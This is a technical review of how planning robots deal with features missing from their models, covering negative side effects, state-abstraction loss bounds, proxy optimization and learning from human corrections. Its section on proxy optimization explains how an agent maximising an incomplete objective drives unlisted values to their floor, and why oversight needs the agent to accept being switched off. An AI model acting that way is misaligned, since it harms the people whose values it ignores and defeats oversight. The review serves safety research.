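# How AI agents should act on features their designers deliberately left out of the model

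## What a model leaves out and why

An AI agent that plans ahead, such as a delivery robot, uses a model that describes the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, what each action leads to, and how good the results are. A person or team, here called the designer, writes that model or sets up the process that learns it. No model covers the whole world. The designer never thought of some of the missing features, and cut others to keep planning manageable or withheld them so that the agent could not act on them. An agent working in a real building will eventually encounter something its model lacks, and the right response depends a good deal on why it is missing.

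### Markov decision processes and the rug

The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, define it by four components: a finite set of states; a finite set of actions; a reward function R(x, a), which gives the payoff for taking action a in state x; and a transition model P(x′ | x, a), which gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′. A policy assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The best achievable value V* satisfies

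V*(x) = max over a of [ R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V*(x′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states x′. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that attains this maximum. Anything that appears in neither the states, the transitions nor the reward cannot affect the choice.

Designers usually describe a state by its features, variables that each record one aspect of the world. Guestrin and colleagues give the example of a computer network, with one feature for each machine that records whether it is working or has failed. A network of m machines then has 2^m states, so each added two-valued feature doubles the number of states.

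The running example here comes from Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model holds everything that bears on speed. The shortest path crosses a rug, and pushing the box over the rug dirties it, but the model contains nothing about that. Suppose the direct route takes ten moves, three of them over the rug, and the way round takes fourteen. At one unit of time per move the planner compares 10 with 14 and crosses the rug. In their experiments the researchers set a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. With 5 added for each push over the rug, the direct route would cost 25 and the robot would go round. (The study keeps time and penalty in separate reward functions; adding them just makes the arithmetic short.)

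The dirty rug is a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its model does not represent. The study assigns a probability of the side effect to each pair of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and an environment. The penalty also depends on how much the user minds. The same ten moves are therefore harmless on a bare floor, harmful on a rug, and perhaps tolerable to an owner in a hurry, so a designer who ships one robot to many homes cannot specify a single penalty that fits them all.

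### Where a feature can be missing

The rug can be missing from the robot's observations, from its transition model or from its reward.

First, a model can leave features out of the agent's observations. If the robot registers only its position and whether it is pushing the box, it cannot tell a room with a rug from a room without one. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study this problem in agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Their example is a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A car trained there will drive confidently past an ambulance on a real road, because it cannot distinguish states with an ambulance from states without one, and more practice in the simulator cannot teach it to. The researchers call a simulator state a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one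 of the real situations that the state represents. One report of an unacceptable action therefore proves a blind spot, but no number of favourable reports can rule one out, since the bad case may not have come up yet.

A model can also include a feature in its states but omit the rule that connects it to the agent's actions. The robot might register the rug and its condition but still predict that the rug will stay clean. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) examines a deliberate version of this, in which the planner keeps only some of each action's possible outcomes and rescales their probabilities. In the paper's example, a robot on a sidewalk has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and a 0.02 probability at low speed. If the reduced model omits sliding, the plan doesn't account for the difference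 in danger between the two speeds. If the robot does slide, it has no planned action and has to stop in the street to compute one.

Last, the robot may see the rug, predict the dirt and go ahead anyway, because its reward doesn't penalize dirt. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment, they write, "may implicitly express indifference" over the rest. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, define the reward as a weighted sum of features, so a feature that the designer leaves out has, in effect, a weight of zero. In one of their test rooms, the number of broken vases is among the features, but the specified reward gives weight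 only to reaching a purple door, and a robot that follows this reward walks over the vase.

The box-pushing experiments belong with these reward cases, although the study introduces the rug as a detail absent from the model. The robot's state includes the surface type of its current cell, so the robot could tell rug from floor and lacked only the penalty. This makes its problem much easier than that of a robot that cannot represent a rug.

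The model itself cannot prompt better behaviour in any of these cases. A policy is a function of the model's states, so two rooms that the model treats as one state get the same action. The agent can respond to the rug only if some other channel reveals it. That channel may be raw sensor data, such as a camera image from which the model keeps only the box's position. It may also be a person who stops the robot, or general knowledge that people like their rugs clean. How much the agent needs to know depends on the channel. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) note in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, that when a person gives feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the side effect. An agent that has to identify side effects unaided needs broader knowledge of the world, because it may see the scratch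 it has left on a wall and have no indication that scratches are bad.

Feedback also works less well when the agent's observations leave out a relevant feature. The person judges real situations, but the agent records each judgement under its own coarser states, so it can receive both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" for what looks like the same case. Ramakrishnan and colleagues partly get round this by assuming that the missing feature correlates with features the agent does have. Ambulances tend to be large, for example, so size can help the agent predict where it should ask for help. Shah and colleagues add another source of information, the state of the room when the robot arrives. If the vases are intact in a room where someone has been walking about, that person probably took care not to break them. However, their method relies on hand-coded features, so it can infer a missing weight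 for broken vases only if the agent already has a feature that represents them.

### What the absence of a feature means

A planner acts as though its actions can't change a feature left out of its model, and as though any change to that feature wouldn't matter. The designer may have intended neither assumption and may simply not have specified anything about the feature.

Philosophers of science distinguish abstracting from idealizing. In *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, Jones (2008) quotes Steffen Ducheyne's definitions: scientists abstract from a property when their model omits it, and they idealize it when the model replaces it with a different property. The designer of the box-pushing robot abstracted from the rug, but the robot behaves as if the designer had idealized the whole floor as bare. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and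 colleagues (2021) built an agent with an explicit substitution of this kind. Its task was to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a ten-by-ten grid, but it could not perceive colour and acted as if every object were green. Given 100 of its recorded decisions, a program that knew the true colours and the correct policy assigned 70% probability to the correct diagnosis, that the agent perceived distances but not colour. The formalism allows for an agent that makes no assumption about a missing feature, but an ordinary planner must make one because it has to compute a definite value for every route.

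Work on logical representations of action ran into the opposite difficulty, because in ordinary logic nothing follows from the absence of a statement. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* explains that the designer must therefore write frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. For instance, when a robot drops something, the colours of objects stay the same. A realistic domain needs a great many of these axioms. One remedy is a procedure that generates them from the list of effects, assuming that the designer has listed every effect. A Markov decision process includes the same assumption for everything outside its states, without anyone having to write it down.

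In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of his paper on circumscription, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) showed how much people rely on such suppositions. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual representation records only the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It allows at most 32 states and yields a solution in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The setter objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and the solver replies that it doesn't say there isn't one. After the setter rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The solver also objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or have no oars.

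No list of extra conditions will satisfy this solver, because he lacks the convention that nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text mentions or what follows from the text and common sense. McCarthy formalizes this convention as circumscription. As he explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, from the same paper, circumscription assumes that things satisfy a given predicate only if the known facts require them to. Under this assumption, there is no bridge, and the boat works because nothing in the facts prevents its use. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream, the conclusion that there is no bridge no longer follows.

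A closed-world reading treats whatever a description omits as absent, while an open-world reading treats it as unknown. McCarthy reserved the closed-world reading for puzzles. He observed that someone sitting by a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis, so in real life circumscription is only "a rule of conjecture". A program that has made a plan based on such a conjecture might carry it out at once, or might first look for facts that would change it. McCarthy did not think that probabilities could replace the convention, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they even think of sea monsters or bridges. Similarly, the box-pushing robot cannot assign a probability to a rug for which it has no variable.

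A closed-world rule handles the bridge well and the rug badly. The bridge is an unmentioned opportunity, and a solver who takes it misses the point of the exercise. The rug brings an unmentioned risk of damage, so a robot that sticks to the description gets this case wrong. A strict open-world rule would spare the rug, but the robot would also have to rule out leaks and sea monsters before it moved the box. One reason to lean towards caution, offered by Amodei and colleagues, is that side effects tend to be negative on average, because they disrupt a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. That average doesn't settle what to do about a particular rug, but knowing why the designer left it out helps.

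### Why designers leave features out

The survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar gives the fullest account of how models come to be incomplete. Two of the causes are old problems of specification. The qualification problem is how to list every condition on which an action's normal result depends (to row a boat, it must have no leak and the oars must be there). The ramification problem is how to list every indirect consequence of an action. A third cause is that more complete models take more computation. Simulators have the same problems, since designers build them too.

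The survey gives three reasons why an agent may have no prior knowledge of its side effects: they are hard to identify in advance, conditions in use differ from those in testing, and people differ in what they mind. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. The objective was exactly what the users wanted, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could startle the birds by edging forward. The developers later added this knowledge.

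*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract, which suggests reasons for omissions beyond oversight and limited means. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, for example, has no term covering a hurricane that wipes out the crop. Economists have several explanations for such gaps. The parties may not foresee the contingency, may decide that working out and drafting a term would cost more than it is worth, or may be unable to describe the contingency in a way that a court could verify. They may also postpone the question until they know more, or leave a term out for strategic reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels for most of these reasons in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025)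 extends the argument to language models. The strategic motive carries over least directly, because designers do not bargain with their machines, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a classifier that can generalise better to new settings if its designer hides from it which setting its training data came from.

Three kinds of omission matter when an agent has to decide what to do about a missing feature. An accidental gap is a feature the designer did not think of or did not know would matter. The other two kinds are deliberate. A simplification is a feature the designer left out because they judged it irrelevant or too resource-intensive to represent. An exclusion is a feature the designer left out so that the agent would not base its behaviour on it. The table gives a version of the rug example for each kind.

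| | Accidental gap | Simplification | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The designer tested the robot on bare floors and never thought of rugs. | A washable mat lies on the route, and the designer left it out to keep planning fast. | In every training room the rug lay beside the destination. The designer hid it so that the robot would not learn to head for rugs. |
| What the designer knew | Nothing about the rug, or not that pushing a box over it does damage. | That the mat was there and would get dirty, and that this hardly mattered. | That the rug was there and that the robot would come to rely on it. |
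| If the agent ignores the feature | It dirties the rug on every trip. | Nothing goes wrong, until the owner replaces the mat with a silk rug. | It navigates as intended, though it may still dirty a rug if the designer was thinking only of navigation. |
| If the agent puts the feature back | Usually little goes wrong beyond a slower route, though the agent may misjudge how much the owner minds. | Planning slows down, and the robot makes detours to protect a mat that nobody worries about. | It heads for rugs and goes astray in any room where the rug lies somewhere else. |

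Designers simplify a model to keep it small, and it is easy to underestimate how quickly a model grows as features are added. On a grid of 15 by 15 cells, the size used in the box-pushing experiments, position and a yes-or-no feature for pushing the box give 450 states. Tracking whether each of twenty rug cells was clean or dirty would raise the number to about 470 million. Postponed decisions also count as simplifications here, because settling them now would take too much effort, but they fit less neatly because the designer expects them to matter later.

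The literature on side effects often groups accidental gaps and simplifications together as model incompleteness. The box-pushing study treats details the designer "overlooked" and details designers ignore as unrelated to the task as sources of the same problem. The survey likewise groups the difficulty of specification with computational demands. This is reasonable when counting side effects such as dirtied rugs, because the damage is the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

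This difference matters considerably for the robot's next decision. If the designer never thought of rugs, their absence from the model is no evidence of what the designer wants, and a single complaint from the owner should outweigh it. If the designer considered the mat and dropped it, its absence is some evidence that the robot can ignore it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, whose sidewalk robot plans with a deliberately simplified model, point out that always using the full model would prevent the side effects but "defeats the purpose" of the simplification. Because they know that the purpose is speed, they can restore the missing outcomes only in states likely to lead to danger. With an exclusion, even that selective repair can be a mistake, because an agent that discovers the hidden rug and uses it to navigate has undone what the designer set out to do.

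## When leaving a feature out does no harm

A designer who leaves a washable mat out of a robot's model assumes that the robot would take the same routes if it knew about the mat. The theory of state abstraction gives exact conditions under which that assumption holds, and bounds on how much worse the robot can perform when it only nearly holds.

### State abstraction

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each state x of the full problem to an abstract state φ(x). The agent sees only φ(x). Leaving out a feature is a simple case, in which φ merges all states that differ only in that feature. The thesis gives the example of an agent heading for the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. The agent's sideways position does not affect how soon it gets out, so the abstraction can keep only its position along the hallway.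 If the hallway is a grid N cells wide and M cells long, this reduces N × M states to M.

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman classified abstractions by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the classification and its main results. In the table, the value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and then following a given policy. Q-learning estimates these values from experience.

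| What merged states must share | Does planning with the abstract states give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle if the agent keeps changing its behaviour |
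| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The strictest condition is shared rewards and transitions, which means that every action must earn the same reward in both states and lead to each abstract state with the same probability. The rug meets this condition if the reward counts only time and a push takes one move on any floor. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) points out an exception for policies that depend on the omitted feature. If a robot dawdles whenever it sees a rug, the room with the rug has a lower value under that policy than the same room without it, even though the rug changes nothing in the task.

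Weaker conditions often let the designer merge more states. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world whose states have an X coordinate, a Y coordinate, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and carries a penalty that depends on the current colour, but it is never the best action. A designer who wants to preserve the value of every action must keep the colour, while one who wants to preserve only the best action and its value can drop it. The best action depends only on X, but planning with only X produces a suboptimal policy.

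This last result is surprising, since the abstraction has kept the right action for every state. A variant of the rug example shows what goes wrong. Suppose each push that dirties a mat adds a penalty of 1, so that crossing the mat has a total penalty of 13 (ten moves and three dirty pushes) and going round it has a penalty of 14. The robot should go straight across, just as it would in a bare room. Now suppose it can choose between two rooms with the same layout, one with the mat and one bare. The room with the mat is one move away and the bare room is two moves away, so the true totals are 14 and 12. If the model merges each position in one room with the same position in the other, the robot still acts correctly inside both rooms. But the model no longer distinguishes the rooms, so the robot enters the nearer one and incurs an extra penalty of 2. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement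 Learning* lists the loss for this kind of abstraction as zero, but this means only that a good policy over the abstract states exists, and the planner may not find it.

### Features that matter a little

Few features are exactly irrelevant, and checking often requires the designer to solve the full problem first, which defeats the purpose of abstracting. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study abstractions that merge states when they are merely similar. In their main case, the optimal value of each action may differ between merged states by at most ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that in every state x

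V*(x) − V^φ(x) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

V*(x) is the best achievable value, and V^φ(x) is the value the agent actually gets when it follows the policy that is best in the abstract model. The left side is the reward lost through the abstraction. On the right, γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count (20 when γ is 0.95).

The proof shows why 1/(1 − γ) appears twice. Errors of up to ε per step add up, after discounting, to an error of at most ε/(1 − γ) in the abstract model's action values. The planner may overrate one action by this amount and underrate another by as much, so it can choose an action that is 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It may repeat the mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

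The bound is only useful for small ε. No policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, the bound is at least as large as the greatest possible loss. With γ at 0.95, the highest possible total is 20 and the bound is useful only for ε below 0.025. An ε of 0.001 then guarantees a loss of at most 0.8, or 4% of the maximum total. With γ at 0.99, the same ε allows a loss of up to 20 out of 100, or 20%.

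Abel and colleagues also bound the loss when merged states have similar rewards and transitions. This is easier to check, but the guarantee is much looser:

V*(x) − V^φ(x) ≤ 2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of states in the full problem. For the box-pushing robot's 450 states and a γ of 0.95, ε would have to be below about three in a million to guarantee anything at all.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and a designer who knows the alternatives can often find a tighter one. If each push that dirties the mat adds a penalty of c, the direct route has a total penalty of 10 + 3c and the way round has 14. Within a single room, leaving out the mat therefore does no harm until c exceeds 4/3. But in the choice between two rooms, leaving it out led to the wrong choice at c = 1, so the threshold depends on what else the robot has to decide.

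### Why a simplification depends on its purpose

All the conditions in the table refer to rewards, transitions and actions, so a feature that is irrelevant under one combination of these can be essential under another. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a logo on a cup, which doesn't help predict whether the cup will spill but may be needed to identify a reagent.

If a robot's reward counts only time, the rug meets the strictest condition for being left out. If each push over the rug also carries the penalty of 5, the robot should go around the rug in a room that has one but straight across a bare room, so the merged states no longer share even the best action. The usual way to build the abstract model is to average the merged states, giving some weight p to rooms with a rug. Leaving the rug out amounts to setting p to zero. In the averaged model, the direct route scores 10 + 15p and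 the way around scores 14, where lower is better. The planner therefore goes straight across every room if p is below about 0.27, and above that it makes a needless detour in every bare room.

A change of environment can make the rug relevant even when only time counts. On a thick rug where each push takes three moves, the direct route takes 16 moves and going around is faster. New actions can also make the rug relevant. If the robot gets a fast drive that halves the time of a trip but doesn't work on rugs, it should go straight across a bare room in 5 moves. In a room with a rug, it should go around in 7 moves, because crossing the rug in its normal drive would take 10.

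Walsh and colleagues sample the range of environments with an algorithm that solves example problems, keeps every feature that was relevant in at least one, and drops the rest from later problems. They prove that planning remains optimal if the sample is large, except when the abstraction preserves only the best action. They also warn that a small sample or a rare target problem can leave the agent without a feature it needs. For example, if one home in a hundred has a thick rug, there is an 82% chance that a sample of twenty homes will include no thick rugs.

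The designer's decision to leave out the mat holds for a particular reward, range of homes and set of actions. The finished model usually doesn't include this reasoning. An agent that finds the mat can see that the model omits it, but needs more information to tell whether the circumstances that made it irrelevant still apply.

### When the reward leaves out something people value

Designers also leave out features that matter a great deal, because they are hard to measure or specify. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that keeps optimising such an incomplete objective. A person (the principal) has a utility that rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited by a cost function that also rises with each attribute and must not exceed zero. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. The agent maximises a proxy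 utility that rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and ignores the others.

If the world settles into a final state under this agent, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on something its objective includes.

That may or may not be bad for the person. To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

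- For any utility level u, the states that are affordable and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u.
- The floor of at least one ignored attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, the person's utility is below u once the agent gets close enough to the maximum of its proxy. This holds for any choice of the J attributes and any route the agent takes. With a low enough floor, u can be arbitrarily low, so the possible loss is unlimited. A guarantee this general also requires compactness.

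The proof starts from the states that are feasible with the available resources and have utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, some state s* in it has the highest proxy utility. From s*, the agent can lower an ignored attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. If the ignored attribute's minimum is low enough, the new state is feasible and has higher proxy utility than s*. It must therefore have utility below u, since no state in the set has higher proxy utility than s*. The same is true of every feasible state with higher proxy utility than s*, and an agent that maximises the proxy ends up in one of these states.

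Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with two attributes, happiness h and beauty b. Utility is h + b, neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources require 2^h + 2^b ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. The agent's objective includes only happiness. The agent starts with both at 3 and uses up the spare resources before it gives up any beauty. The last row shows the result if the floor for beauty were −10 instead of zero.

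| Beauty | Highest affordable happiness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Utility rises at first, from 6 to 6.58, and then falls well below where it started. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the agent sacrifices, so a lower floor on beauty only increases the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a content recommendation example with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the proxy includes, utility eventually drops below its starting level.

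Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that harm will occur, because a floor may prevent it. If both attributes start at 2, for a utility of 4, an agent that pursues only happiness ends at a utility of 4.25, which is an improvement. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail in much the same way under those functions.

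Neth's alternative, called Actual Balance, requires that some ignored attribute is now above its floor and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The case that starts at 3 meets this condition, but the case that starts at 2 does not. For the box-pushing robot, the question is whether the owner would rather leave the box where it is than have it delivered across a ruined rug. I think this test is more useful for a real omission because it requires only a comparison with the present state.

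One of the three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the agent to change any attribute that its objective leaves out, an extreme form of limiting its impact. Every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. In the two-attribute case, beauty stays at 3 and happiness rises to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. However, the agent has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

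Another remedy is for the person to check and revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the agent might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, because the person's safest choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an attribute left out of the proxy only as far as doing so raises the proxy's value. The proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. With happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, for example, beauty is four times as sensitive, so the person should switch the proxy to beauty. Utility then rises as long as the sensitivities differ enough and the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

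Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, although people usually use a proxy because they can't measure some attributes. Neth more modestly proposes stopping the agent as soon as things get worse overall, which requires the person to notice the decline and the agent to accept being switched off.

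### Features that learned models drop

In all these cases a designer wrote the model or the objective, but many robots now plan with a world model learned from data. An encoder compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and a second component predicts how actions change it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls a latent state control-sufficient if it preserves the information necessary for optimal decisions. This is close to the requirement in abstraction theory, but training doesn't automatically produce it. The encoder may keep features that are easy to predict and discard ones that are needed for planning.

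Several studies describe how this happens in models that learn by predicting their own future latent states instead of future images. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) explains that an encoder can do well in training by recording little besides features that barely change over time, because these are the easiest to predict. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a subtler failure, "physical representation laziness", in which the encoder still distinguishes between scenes but omits physical information that planning requires. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a feature present in the latent state can have almost no influence on the plan when the planner measures progress by the distance between latent states and the feature barely affects that distance.

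The proposed repairs depend on someone's idea of the task. Hu and colleagues train the model so that its distances match those between task-relevant states, which improves planning in manipulation and navigation tasks. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* uses the positions of task-relevant objects as an extra training signal. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) defines relevance relative to the state of the robot's body. *JEPA-Bisim* groups states with similar transitions, much like the strictest condition in abstraction theory. None of these methods trains the encoder to represent a stain on a rug if the stain doesn't affect how anything moves and nobody has named it as relevant.

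The training data can also lack the feature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. In 20 trials, the robot with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the one with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time.

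A standard accuracy score understated the problem. A simple classifier that used only the camera's encoding correctly labelled 87% of test moments as safe or unsafe, compared with 97% for infrared. But the researchers estimated that the camera's encoding removed only 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for infrared. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill with a probability below 0.2. A model that also had touch data made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

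Kim and colleagues contrast this with a robot whose designer has specified the state variables. If temperature is one of them, the robot can represent uncertainty about its value and act cautiously. A learned model may have no variable for temperature, so it cannot represent that uncertainty. Adding infrared images during training reduced the problem even when the robot later had only the ordinary camera, but it also made the robot more cautious.

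Learned models also change what people can be expected to specify. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) observe in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time, so the two fit together. Someone who gives a goal to a learned model may not know which variables it contains or what they mean, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the system to infer obvious restrictions, as another person would.

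One advantage of a large learned model is that it may represent side effects the user never considered. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal is only to reach the factory, but the model has variables for oil on the ground, so a planner can find a route that includes cleaning up a few cells. They built that model by hand, and they argue that to get the same benefit from learned models, researchers should train them on more effects of each action than any single goal requires. This conflicts with the aim of systems such as *TaskSense* (2026), which filters out task-irrelevant parts of an image before they reach the encoder.

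The designer of a learned model still chooses the sensors, the data and the training objective, and may well intend the model to discard detail, but this is a decision about detail in general rather than any particular feature. If the rug is missing from the latent state, the agent can conclude that the data didn't show it clearly or that it didn't help in training, but not that anyone considered the rug and judged it unimportant. Unless the designer knew what the model had dropped and accepted it, the agent should treat the omission as accidental and infer no purpose from it.

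## How robots notice a missing feature and learn it

A robot can't discover a missing feature by planning with a model that lacks it, so it needs a signal from outside. In most robot experiments, a person provides this signal by pushing the arm, demonstrating the task or describing what went wrong. The robot then has to recognise that nothing in its model explains what the person did. Learning the missing feature is a separate problem with its own methods.

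### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

A robot that learns what people want usually starts with a hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it considers possible. Each function is typically a weighted sum of known features, such as the arm's speed and its distance from the table, and the robot infers the weights from what people do. Many methods keep a probability for every set of weights instead of settling on one best guess. A robot using these methods can still become falsely certain because, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, it works out which hypothesis is correct without considering that they might all be wrong.

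Bayes' rule rescales a robot's probabilities to add up to one, which removes the evidence that every hypothesis fits badly. Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally likely, and a person's push has a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.1 under the other. After the push, the robot assigns them probabilities of 75% and 25%. It would assign the same probabilities if the push had a probability of 0.0003 under one and 0.0001 under the other, even though neither reward function would then come close to explaining the push.

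In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants it near the table and moves there.

The remedy starts from a common model of human behaviour, in which people tend to choose what suits them best but with some noise:

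P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / ∫ exp(−β C_θ(ū)) dū.

C_θ(u) is the cost of push u under the weights θ, including both the resulting trajectory and the person's effort, and the integral runs over all the pushes the person could have made. The number β describes how closely the person's choices follow the cost. At β = 0 every push is equally likely, and as β grows the lowest-cost push becomes almost certain.

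Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer it together with the weights, and they call it situational confidence. If some set of weights explains the push well, a high β fits best. If none does, the person appears to act at random whatever the weights, and β comes out low for all of them. (The researchers fix the length of θ at 1, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.)

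They tried this on full demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot knew three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread over all 19 sets of weights at the lowest values of β.

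### How the robot discounts a push

A push in the middle of a task leaves no time for a full comparison of this kind, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a faster approximation:

1. The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push and computes the feature values of the result.
2. It searches for the weakest push that would have produced the same feature values.
3. It estimates β from the difference in effort: β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)). Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act and λ is the weight on effort.
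4. It uses β̂ and the change in the features to compute p, the probability that the known features explain the push.
5. It updates its weights by θ′ = θ − αp(Φ_D − Φ_R), where Φ_R and Φ_D are the feature totals of the planned and the bent trajectory and α sets the learning speed.

Comparing efforts works because a person who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, a much weaker push would have lowered it just as far, so the person probably wanted something else. For example, with k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared effort of 10 gives a β̂ of 3.5 if the weakest equivalent push has a squared effort of 9, but only 0.39 if the weakest equivalent push has a squared effort of 1. The robot learns from the push in the usual way when p is close to 1 and leaves its weights almost unchanged when p is close to 0.

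To translate β̂ into a probability, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people after telling them which feature to correct. They then varied which features the robot knew. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions from these.

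The main user study, which both papers report, had another 12 participants correct the arm while it learned. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers compared their method with a standard learner that assumes the features it knows explain every push. They measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's trajectory and those of the desired one. The new method had significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001) and performed like the standard learner when the robot knew it (p = 0.9991).

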